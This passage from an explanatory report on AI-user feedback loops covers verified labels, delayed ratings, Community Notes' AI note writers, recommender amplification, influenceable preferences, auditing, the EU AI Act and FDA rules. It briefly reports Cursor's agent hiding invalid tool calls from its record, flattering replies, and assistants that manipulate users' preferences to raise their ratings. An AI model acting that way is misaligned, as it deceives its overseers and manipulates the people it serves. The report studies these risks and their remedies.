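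Randomness is also easy to lose in practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* compared scans that radiologists read in an AI-supported viewer with scans they read without AI support. The list of waiting scans already showed which ones the AI considered normal. Some radiologists read those in the AI-supported viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, partly because mixing viewers made it awkward to discuss suspicious scans together. This left the comparison group with a disproportionate number of suspicious scans, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan.

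A holdout gives the developer a fair measurement of the AI's errors and of what its advice adds for people who already use it. It doesn't correct anything by itself, since α falls only if the developer trains on the repaired data.

### Keeping a stock of verified answers

A developer can also keep a collection of cases whose answers come from outside the loop, such as laboratory results or thermometer readings, and mix some of them into every round of training. If a share *v* of the training labels is verified and unbiased and the rest carry people's bias, the average bias of the labels is 1 − *v* times people's own. An AI that exaggerates by half then has

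α = 1.5(1 − *v*)

Verifying a fifth of the labels lowers α to 1.2, and verifying a third lowers it to 1. The effect could be larger, because verified labels are also less noisy. Taori and Hashimoto's limit on copied bias also depends on a steady supply of labels the AI has not influenced.

This supply has become harder to protect. Taori and Hashimoto note that developers of machine translation and speech recognition have already found earlier models' output in their training data. A company that wants clean human text or labels therefore has to record the source of each item at collection, since it may be impossible to tell later.

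The verified cases also have to include ones the AI dismissed. A set of only the growths that doctors removed would leave out those that both the doctor and the AI missed. A developer could fill this gap by verifying a random sample of the AI's negative answers, though this would require many tests that find nothing.

Verification is slow and expensive, especially when it takes experts, as it did for Pl@ntNet. A verified collection also goes out of date as the world changes, so developers need to keep adding new cases. For example, a map of where squirrels lived ten years ago is no longer a correct answer. Developers should also keep the cases they use for training separate from those they use for testing. If they repeatedly release whichever version scores best on the same test, they will eventually select versions that suit the test.

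Testing the AI on a set of verified cases measures its bias but not its users'. To find out whether people are also becoming more accurate, the developer has to give them some of the same cases without the AI's advice.

### Waiting for a better judgement

Some advice pleases people at first but disappoints them later. Suppose 80% of users approve of a flattering reply at once but only 40% still think it was good advice a month later, while a franker reply gets 65% at first and 60% a month later. Training on the later judgement instead of instant approval would favour the franker reply. Using later judgements, or better still actual outcomes, could lower α by removing the reward for telling people what they already believe.

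Direct evidence from AI advisers is limited. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that waiting before asking for ratings can reveal advice that people regret following, but probably not false beliefs they still hold. To catch those false beliefs, the reward has to be based on actual outcomes or on the judgment of people the chatbot hasn't persuaded.

Delay is the main drawback. If a harm takes a month to appear and the developer updates the model every five hours, each update can remove only about 1% of the measured error before the swings start to grow, according to the formula for delayed corrections. Fewer people also answer a question a month later, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Other events during that month make it harder to tell how much the advice contributed to the outcome.

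A developer can avoid some of this delay by asking other people for a considered judgement. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes "reinforcement learning from community feedback", which would train models to write corrections that a varied group of readers finds helpful. The social network X now trains a model in much the same way.

### Favouring what opponents agree on

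Community Notes lets X's users attach corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's, and a note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, describe an algorithm that separates how helpful a note is in general from how much it appeals to one side. Leaving out differences in how generous raters are, it works roughly like this:

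expected rating = general helpfulness + slant × rater's viewpoint

Suppose 80 of 100 raters belong to a camp with a viewpoint of +1, and the other 20 to a camp with a viewpoint of −1. Everyone in the first camp likes note A, but only 20% of the second camp does. Note B is liked by 65% of each camp. A wins a simple vote by 84% to 65%. The formula ranks B higher because it gives B a general helpfulness of 65% with no slant, and A a general helpfulness of 60% with a slant of 40%. Unlike the vote, this ranking doesn't depend on which camp has more raters.

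A good note gives readers outside evidence, which raises *c*. If an AI learns from the ratings, the rule also lowers α for biases on which the camps differ. The rule doesn't filter out errors that both camps share, so agreement is only a proxy for accuracy. It seems to have been a good proxy for vaccines. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccination entirely accurate.

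#### Effects and delays

Community notes reduce sharing substantially once they appear, but they often appear late. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023, of which 6,757 received a public note. It compared each noted post with a weighted average of posts that had spread in the same way until the note appeared but never received one themselves. After the note appeared, noted posts got 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes than the comparison average. Over a post's whole life, the reductions were only 12% and 13%, because much of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

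| Time from post to note | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 50% | 25% |
| 12–23 hours | 44% | 12% |
| 23–47 hours | 39% | 4% |
| Over 47 hours | 6% | 0.1% |

Posts that receive quick notes may also differ in other ways, so speed might not explain the whole pattern. Very late notes were followed by more views and replies than expected, perhaps because they drew attention to forgotten posts.

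Other research is less consistent. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) cites two analyses by the same researchers. The first found that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61%, while the later one found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Both results could be true if notes work well once they appear but arrive too late, or on too few posts, to change overall engagement. These studies also measure sharing, which can fall without anyone changing their mind.

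The delay comes from both writing and rating notes. For health-related posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median wait of 10.4 hours for the first note and another 7.2 hours for a verdict. About 88% of the notes never received enough ratings for a verdict.

#### When an AI writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues, who work for the company that runs the system, report that the daily number of helpful notes from human and AI writers combined had risen by 86% a year later. In June 2026, the company's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of helpful ones, and used only 22% of the ratings. When it and another writer wrote notes on the same post, it was first 60% of the time.

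This system has all the parts of a correcting loop. The target is a note that opposing raters find helpful, and their ratings are the measurement. X compares each AI writer's successes and failures by calculating

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes

and adjusts how much the writer may publish. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. The company's writer also makes its own adjustments. It deletes notes that early ratings suggest will fail, sometimes after only three ratings, and compares new drafts with its recent successes and failures. Deleted notes still count against the writer's quota, so it can't improve its record by hiding mistakes, as Cursor's agent did when its invalid tool calls dropped out of the data.

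The measurement may become less independent over time. Raters now learn what a good note looks like partly from notes written by one AI, and the AI learns from their ratings. If raters come to prefer the AI's style, its hit rate will rise even if its notes are no more accurate. Regular fact-checks by people outside the system could detect this.

Other AI writers have had more mixed results. In a field test reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), 13% of the AI's notes reached helpful status and 1% were judged unhelpful, compared with 18% and 4% of human notes. The AI's notes tended to arrive later and so collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's chance of reaching helpful status.

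X has also tried having volunteers improve an AI's draft, but revisions seem to come faster than ratings. De and colleagues analysed 19,146 versions of these "collaborative notes". Revision made the notes more helpful on average, especially when the volunteers had challenged the draft's main claim. Yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. Each revision has to collect ratings from scratch, and only 41% of the people who rated the first version came back for the second. The median collaborative note attracted 5 raters across all its versions, compared with 23 for human notes.

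The comparison isn't entirely fair, because three quarters of the posts with collaborative notes had no other notes, and these posts may have been harder to check. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings forward from one version of a note to the next, using the ratings of people who rated both to estimate how everyone else's opinion would have changed.

### Making small changes that can be undone

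Slower updates don't change whether an error grows, but they give a developer more time to notice it, which helps only if somebody is measuring. If the growers' reliance on the frost adviser is 0.2, their independent correction is 0.05, and α is 1.5, their bias grows by 5% a round. If each update moves the AI only a fifth of the way towards what it would learn from the latest data, the long-run growth falls to about 2.4%, and the bias doubles in roughly 29 rounds instead of 14. Smaller updates also slow the correction of errors. With an independent correction of 0.15, the bias would shrink by 5% a round with full updates but only 2.1% with the smaller ones.

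A developer should also be able to restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Users may still hold errors they learned from the withdrawn version, though, and their answers can carry those errors into the next round of training. If the developer first releases a new version to a small random group, it can affect fewer people, and the developer can compare them with users who still have the old version.

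*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021), a study at Facebook (now Meta), examined slower updates in simulations and then tested a different remedy on real users. Its model assumes that seeing a recommended item makes people like that kind of item a little more if they already lean towards it, and a little less if they don't. The recommender then adapts to their new tastes. Under these assumptions, Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the system never settles at a stable balance and the estimated preferences keep growing stronger.

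They then simulated a platform where 1% of 100,000 items were problematic. Even when they removed most of these, leaving only 0.1%, the recommender increasingly suggested the remaining ones to users who were inclined to like them. Acceptable items that shared some features with the problematic ones helped lead the recommender to them. Making the updates smaller over time weakened the effect and kept the recommendations more varied.

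The researchers could not feasibly change how a live system learned, so they adjusted its video scores directly. They identified Facebook users for whom more than 25% of recommended videos over a week contained borderline nudity, which the platform permitted. For one group of 37,000, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, and they left the scores unchanged for a second group of the same size. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively fewer of these videos and interacted with content up to 2% more.

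The result shows that weakening a loop need not reduce engagement, at least over three weeks. Users' tastes may not have changed, since lowering a video's score makes it appear less often whatever people want. The live test didn't use slower updates, so it provides little evidence about their effects. Engagement is an awkward measure of success here, because a recommender that amplified people's preferences could increase it too.

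### What recommender studies have tested

Few proposed remedies have been tested over several rounds of feedback with real users. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers for methods tested while the model kept updating. They found 24, of which 22 concerned recommenders. Fourteen of the 24 used only simulation, seven used only live tests, and three used both.

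The usual alternative is to split an existing dataset, train on one part and test on the other. Stoecker and colleagues cite an earlier survey of work on popularity bias, the tendency to favour already popular items, in which 115 of 127 studies used only such offline tests. They also cite simulations in which a remedy reduced bias at first but not over many rounds of retraining, so a method can pass an offline test and still fail later.

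The live tests are more realistic, but they mostly didn't measure bias. Seven of the ten studies with a live test reported only performance. Click-through rate was among the most common performance measures in the review, and a feedback loop can raise it just by making people want what they are shown. So the remedies with the most realistic tests often lack evidence that they corrected anything. Much of the evidence about fairness comes from simulated users whose reactions the researchers chose.

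### One adviser worked through

The frost adviser shows how a designer might choose between methods. With α = 1.5, *k* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.05, the loop multiplier is

*m* = 1 + 0.2 × (1.5 − 1) − 0.05 = 1.05

and a bias of 3 points grows to 4.9 in ten rounds. Suppose a fifth of the farms have thermometers. If the developer replaces those growers' estimates in the training data with the actual readings, α falls to 1.2 and *m* to 0.99. The bias now shrinks, but after ten rounds it is still 2.7 points.

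Alternatively, the developer could leave the model unchanged and send every grower a monthly comparison of their first estimates with nearby thermometer readings. If this raises *c* to 0.15, *m* falls to 0.95 and the bias to 1.8 points. The AI's exaggeration reaches people only through their reliance on it, so lowering α by 0.3 reduces *m* by 0.06, while raising *c* by 0.1 reduces it by 0.1. But the comparisons help only if growers read them, while retraining the model requires nothing from growers. Doing both would bring *m* down to 0.89 and the bias to 0.9 points.

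The developer would need a lot of data to detect any of this. When frost comes on 20% of nights, it takes about 6,400 readings to measure the bias to within about half a point, and more if neighbouring farms freeze on the same nights. After one round, multipliers of 1.05 and 0.99 lead to biases that differ by less than 0.2 points, so a developer who adjusted the system after every round would mostly be reacting to noise.

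Telling the growers to trust the AI less would shrink the frost bias if it cut their reliance from 0.2 to 0.05. But suppose the same AI also advises on rain, where the growers again start with a bias of 3 points and the AI halves the bias it learns (α = 0.5).

| Change | *m* for frost | Frost bias after ten rounds | *m* for rain | Rain bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 4.9 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
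| Thermometer readings in frost training | 0.99 | 2.7 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Monthly frost comparisons | 0.95 | 1.8 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Less reliance on all advice | 0.975 | 2.3 | 0.925 | 1.4 |

Lower reliance more than doubles the remaining error about rain, because the growers now ignore good advice as well as bad. A single figure for reliance doesn't separate the two. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs, records people's first answers, then counts separately how often they abandon a wrong answer when the AI is right and how often they keep a right answer when the AI is wrong.

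Suppose that on 100 nights a grower and the AI disagree about whether frost will come, and the AI is right on 60 of them. A grower who switches to the AI's answer half the time, regardless of who is right, is correct on 50 nights. One who switches a quarter of the time is correct on 45. A grower who switches on 70% of the nights when the AI is right and 20% of the nights when it is wrong also switches on 50 nights in total, but is correct on 74. To choose that well, growers need to know in which conditions the AI tends to be wrong, so the developer has to measure its errors separately for each kind of advice and tell growers the results.

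## Who decides what counts as an error, and who checks the system?

A developer who wants to correct people's errors has to decide what counts as one. That decision is easy to defend for facts that anyone can check, harder for forecasts, and hardest for values.

The *Sinea* mistake was factual. A close look at the insect can settle which species it is, and the users who entered the wrong name presumably wanted the right one, so few people would object if iNaturalist steered them towards it. Users still need a way to challenge the standard for what counts as correct, because it can go out of date, as the range map did for grey squirrels.

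With forecasts, the developer has to act before the answer is known. If the frost adviser gives a 20% chance of frost and a grower estimates 40%, one frost-free morning doesn't show whose estimate was better. A hundred similar nights would show it, because about 20 frosts would support the AI and about 40 would support the grower. But some forecasts have no similar cases to learn from. People find out whether a new railway covers its costs within 30 years only long after deciding to build it, and they never find out if the forecast stops the project. An AI can show people its reasons and its record on such questions, but a developer has little basis for treating disagreement as an error.

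No measurement can settle whether a town should build flats on its playing field. An AI can correct a resident who thinks the plan is for 500 flats when it is for 50, but it can't work out how much the field is worth compared with the homes. If it moves everyone towards the average opinion, it reduces disagreement without correcting anything. The AI's developer can still defend a standard for the discussion, such as giving everyone the same facts and the best arguments on each side.

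Many decisions involve facts, forecasts and values. An AI that advises recruiters, for example, deals with whether an applicant has a qualification, how well they would do the job, and how much weight to give potential relative to experience. The developer can check the qualification and, for people who get the job, compare the forecast with their later performance. The employer should decide how much weight to give potential, within legal limits.

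### When the system changes what people want

Letting users set the standard on questions of taste or value doesn't settle what counts as an error if the system also changes what users want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant may have caused this change by soothing her worries about her health, because that pleased her more than encouragement to eat well.

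Suppose the assistant could refuse every request Alice makes, allow one order a week, or order whatever she asks for and reassure her. The table gives invented scores out of 10 for how Alice would rate each option at the start, after months of reassurance, and on reflection, meaning if she were calm, well informed and aware of how the assistant had influenced her.

| What the assistant does | Alice at the start | Alice later | Alice on reflection |
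|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every request | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Allows one order a week | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Orders anything and reassures her | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| No assistant | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Each version of Alice prefers a different assistant. Even if her reflective wishes seem the best standard, someone has to estimate them, because nobody can ask the reflective Alice, who may never exist. That person's own values can easily influence the estimate.

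Developers who train a system on satisfaction are still making this choice through their training method. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but seeing one would make him love them. He would rate the first at −100 and each later one at +100. Suppose showing him none scores 0. Showing him one in each of three rounds scores −300 by his original preferences and +300 by his final ones. Scoring each round by his preferences at the time gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises this total will convert him.

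According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time come closest to adding up how users feel in each round. Chatbots are usually trained on people's ratings of finished answers, which is closer to using what people want at the end. Some other methods learn a person's preferences once and then serve those, which can also go badly. If Bob already loves conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him and push him back towards them if he loses interest.

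Making a system short-sighted doesn't reliably solve the problem either. It would stop the system from converting Bob, because doing so benefits the system only from the third round. But a system that optimizes only for the next click has an incentive to show clickbait, which gets the click and disappoints the user later. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored systems that plan further ahead.

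Bob's ratings alone don't show that the system wronged him. Someone who came to like vegetables or a difficult kind of music, rather than conspiracy theories, could give the same ratings and be glad his taste had changed, so a developer who sees only the ratings can't tell the two cases apart.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find that each can either encourage unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. Their most careful proposal allows a system to influence someone only if every version of the person that could result would rate the system at least as highly as having none. In the table, only the weekly limit passes, and if the later Alice scored it 4 instead of 6, none of the assistants would pass. In Bob's case, the system can only do nothing. The examples are deliberately simple and assume that the developer knows exactly how people's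 preferences change, so the choice would be at least as hard in practice. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without solving this problem first.

### Is deliberate correction manipulation?

Someone who builds a correcting loop chooses a target for other people's beliefs, measures how far their beliefs are from it, and changes what those people see until their beliefs move closer. A propagandist could use the same system with a different target. The people whose beliefs change may not notice, and leading someone to a true belief without their knowledge still bypasses their judgement. A company that does this to hundreds of millions of people also has great power, and any mistake in its target reaches all of them.

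The hiring experiment supports part of this objection, because advice that contradicted stereotypes moved people's choices as much as advice that matched them. Wilson and Caliskan argue that such hidden influence threatens people's ability to make their own decisions. But they also say that an intentional corrective bias can make diagnoses more accurate or help distribute resources more fairly.

One answer is that the developer can disclose what the system is trying to correct and on what evidence. This removes the secrecy but may not weaken the influence. Cheng and colleagues found that people who knew a reply came from an AI were just as affected by it. Disclosure is more useful when it includes the evidence itself, because a grower who sees last month's thermometer readings next to their own estimates can check the correction and reject it.

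Developers can also ask for consent. Alice asked for help with her diet, much as a student hires a tutor to point out mistakes. But her initial consent conflicts with what she wants later, and a system that changes what people want could also make them more willing to consent. Consent covers only the person who gives it. A recruiter may accept an AI's corrections, but the applicants affected by those corrections have had no say.

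User control goes further by letting people see the uncorrected advice, change the target or switch the correction off. Some of the people who most need correction will probably switch it off, since participants in the chatbot experiments tended to see affirming chatbots as unbiased and questioning ones as biased. They have a right to do so on matters of taste, but the case for letting a doctor switch off a correction is weaker, because the error would harm the patient.

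The most fundamental reply is that no adviser is neutral. Carroll and colleagues argue that most AI systems will change their users' preferences, whether or not anyone intends it. If a developer refuses to choose a direction for that change, the reward signal, the training data and commercial pressure will still shift those preferences. On this view, influence is better when someone has examined it.

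A critic can answer that unavoidable side effects don't give a company permission to change people's beliefs deliberately, and that it could try to influence them as little as possible instead. But to do that, the company would have to estimate what people would have believed without the system and aim for that, which would preserve any errors they already had. Minimal influence is a reasonable aim when the question is about values, but a poor one when a patient misunderstands the dose of a medicine.

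The objection therefore seems strongest when a system covertly changes people's values, and weakest when it openly shows them evidence about facts. A developer can ask whether a correction would still work if people knew exactly how it operated. The growers' monthly comparison would still work, but a chatbot that quietly left out one side's arguments probably wouldn't, because users who knew would look for those arguments elsewhere.

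### What an outside auditor would need

Developers who choose the target, run the system and measure the results have an interest in finding that it works. An outside auditor would need them to write down the target in advance, so that they can't change it to fit the results. The auditor would also need three kinds of records:

- **Holdout results**, which show how people judge without the AI's advice.
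- **Update logs**, which show when each version was released, who received it, what data the developer trained it on and which tests it passed. With these, the auditor can match a change in users to a change in the model.
- **Outcomes by group**, because an average can hide serious harm to a few people, as in the experiment where a model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in 2% of its users.

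A mathematical model can help explain these records. Suppose frost comes on 20% of nights, growers' unaided estimates average 23%, and the AI's average 24.5%. The growers' bias is 3 points and the AI's is 4.5, so α is 1.5. The developer then withholds the AI from a random group of growers. A month later, unaided estimates average 23.15% among growers who used the AI and 22.85% in the holdout group.

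Without the AI, the bias fell from 3 points to 2.85, so *c* is 0.05. The AI raised the other group's estimates by 0.3 points, a fifth of the 1.5-point gap between the growers and the AI, so *k* is 0.2. The loop multiplier is therefore 1.05, and the error will keep growing if nothing changes. Without the holdout, the auditor would know that the bias had grown by 5%, but not whether the AI was responsible. The auditor could also use these values to estimate what a proposed fix would do before the developer releases it.

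Dean and colleagues call models of this type formal interaction models. Each user has an internal state, such as a belief or a taste, and the model specifies how the AI's output changes that state, how the state affects the user's behaviour, and how the behaviour changes the AI. In the 2025 version of their paper, they call for developers and auditors to use such models. The models have four main uses: specifying the loop well enough to simulate it, monitoring it in practice, anticipating its effects, and controlling those effects.

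A simulator needs a model that spells out every reaction, while a simpler model is better for understanding what drives an effect. An auditor monitoring a system needs a model whose quantities they can measure. Clicks and watch time are easy to record, but a user's state of mind may be impossible to observe. The auditor can sometimes infer it from behaviour, but if two states would produce the same clicks, more clicks won't distinguish them. The frost example avoids this problem by asking growers for their estimates.

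A model that fits badly can also be informative. Recommender research often assumes that people react to the same kind of item in the same way each time, but Dean and colleagues cite a test that showed this was false. An auditor who relied on that assumption could mistake a change in users for a change in the content. Dean and colleagues also found that most of the recommender models they reviewed were for anticipating or controlling effects, and that more work was needed on monitoring, which is what auditors need most.

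Measuring outcomes by group can require sensitive data, such as people's race or health, which European privacy law restricts. The EU's AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the Act to extend this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems.

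### What European law requires

Article 15(4) of the AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after their release. Providers must develop these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures. The article also requires all high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise from their interaction with people.

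These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys. The European Parliament and Council explain that compliance was harder than expected because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems were late. For some products, the Commission may limit the requirements in Article 15 if existing safety law protects people equally well, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

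Article 15(4) doesn't define bias, so providers still have to choose a standard. It also doesn't specify whether a model "continues to learn" if its developer freezes it and releases a retrained version every few months. Many general-purpose chatbots fall outside the high-risk category, even though people ask them for personal advice.

The article only partly covers changes in users. If an AI makes recruiters more biased and their decisions become its next training data, its biased output has influenced its input, so the article seems to apply. If the model stays fixed and only the recruiters change, there may be no loop of the kind the article describes. Article 14 of the Act also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. That helps, but the experiments with warnings suggest that people can be aware of the risk in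 general and still absorb particular errors.

The Act's monitoring rules could fill some of this gap. Providers must collect and review experience from a system's use to see whether the system needs correction. According to the recital quoted by the AI Act Explorer, this is key to dealing with systems that keep learning. A provider could also monitor changes in users' unaided judgement. The duty to report serious incidents is less likely to help, because the Act defines them by consequences such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. A gradual change in what users believe would rarely qualify by itself.

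### What the FDA requires for medical AI

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. A significant change to a device normally needs a new application, but under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can get advance approval for a "predetermined change control plan" and then make the planned changes without applying again. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects.

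The plan is optional, as officials stressed in a webinar (transcript, FDA's *Final Guidance*, 2025), and the guidance itself consists of recommendations. But a manufacturer with an approved plan has to follow it. According to the FDA's 2024 version of the guidance, departing from a plan would generally make the device illegal to sell. That version covers both updates that people approve and "continuous learning", in which software updates the model automatically. It also recommends telling users that updates may change how the device performs.

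The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reports that, under the current guidance, manufacturers should have procedures for monitoring devices in real use. The procedures should specify how often the manufacturer checks performance, what triggers action and how to restore an earlier version. They should also detect changes in performance for particular groups of patients. An auditor would want much of the same information.

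A plan covers changes to the device, so it doesn't cover doctors who come to rely on it more or lose a skill. Monitoring might detect the consequences, but only if the manufacturer measures how doctors perform with and without the device.

An update could also follow its plan and still do harm. Suppose a plan allows yearly retraining as long as the new model's predictions match the latest patient outcomes. The retrained model in the earlier hospital example would pass this test, because its predictions matched the records, even though it stopped warning doctors about patients who needed extra treatment. The FDA could prevent this by approving the plan only if the manufacturer also estimates what patients' risk would be without the extra treatment.

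Regulators have limited experience with devices that keep learning. The FDA had not authorised any adaptive AI device by late 2024, Healthcare Dive reported. Chatbots are at an even earlier stage. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the US market in September 2026 used generative AI in a regulated way. In August, the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how to assess the risks of such devices and monitor them after release. The paper contains 26 questions and no proposed policy changes, as the consultancy Innolitics notes in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The public had until 19 October to respond.
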